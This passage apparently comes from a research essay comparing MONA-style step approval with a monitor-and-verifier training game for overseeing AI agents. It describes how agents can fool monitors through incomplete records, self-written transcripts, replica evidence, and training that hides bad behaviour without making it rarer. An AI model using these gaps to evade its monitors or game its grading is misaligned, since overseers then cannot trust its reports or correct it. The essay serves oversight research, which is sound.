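A smaller monitor with 3 billion parameters controlled the largest agent about as well. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that weak models could supervise stronger ones. But the verifier was still as large as the agent, so the experiment didn't test a system in which every supervisor is weaker than the agent.

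### Judging steps in advance or checking runs afterwards

MONA requires an overseer who can judge a step before its results are known, while the game requires a complete record and a verifier that seldom makes mistakes. MONA could fail to stop a robot from pushing toys under the sofa if the overseer can't see the movement or mistakes it for tidying. In the game, the monitor would catch this if the record included every movement. But if the record is only the video from the doorway, the monitor sees no more than the owner does.

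Completeness is also hard to guarantee when the agent helps to produce the record. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) points out that a language-model agent writes the transcript its grade depends on. It proposes checking every requirement of the task against evidence the agent cannot write, and giving a reward only if all the checks pass. In Li and colleagues' search and shopping tasks, the software recorded every tool use, which met this standard for the behaviour they measured. A household robot would need sensors it couldn't interfere with.

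Even a complete record may not show whether a result is misleading. In the vault example, a monitor could read every command sent to the machinery without detecting that the diamond on camera was a replica. The verifier couldn't confirm an accusation that neither model could interpret. MONA handles this case better in principle, because the overseer can withhold approval from steps that make no sense, but the owner then loses any good plan that is too complicated for the overseer to follow.

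Farquhar and colleagues object more directly to penalties from a monitor, warning that ordinary reinforcement learning against a monitor can make bad behaviour harder to detect instead of rarer, as in the loan task, where the monitor reported almost nothing. Li and colleagues train over whole runs against a monitor, but they keep retraining the monitor. Their search and shopping results are good evidence that this worked there, because they counted forbidden tool use from the software's records, not from the monitor's reports. However, those records cover only the tools the researchers knew to count.

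The game also doesn't guarantee good performance. Because the monitor has nothing to report about honest policies, the agent still chooses the one with the highest J_obs among them. In the NumPy example, verbose logging is honest, so an assistant whose user distrusts quiet logs would still choose it and waste the user's time. A robot that cleans only the attic because that is the only room its owner inspects is also not deceiving anyone. An overseer using MONA could give more credit for cleaning the other rooms, if they knew those rooms needed it.

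Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with methods that help people judge individual steps. A trained monitor with a verifier could be one such method. To preserve MONA's protection, the monitor would have to judge each step using only the record up to that point, and apply any penalty to that step alone. Neither team has tested the combination.
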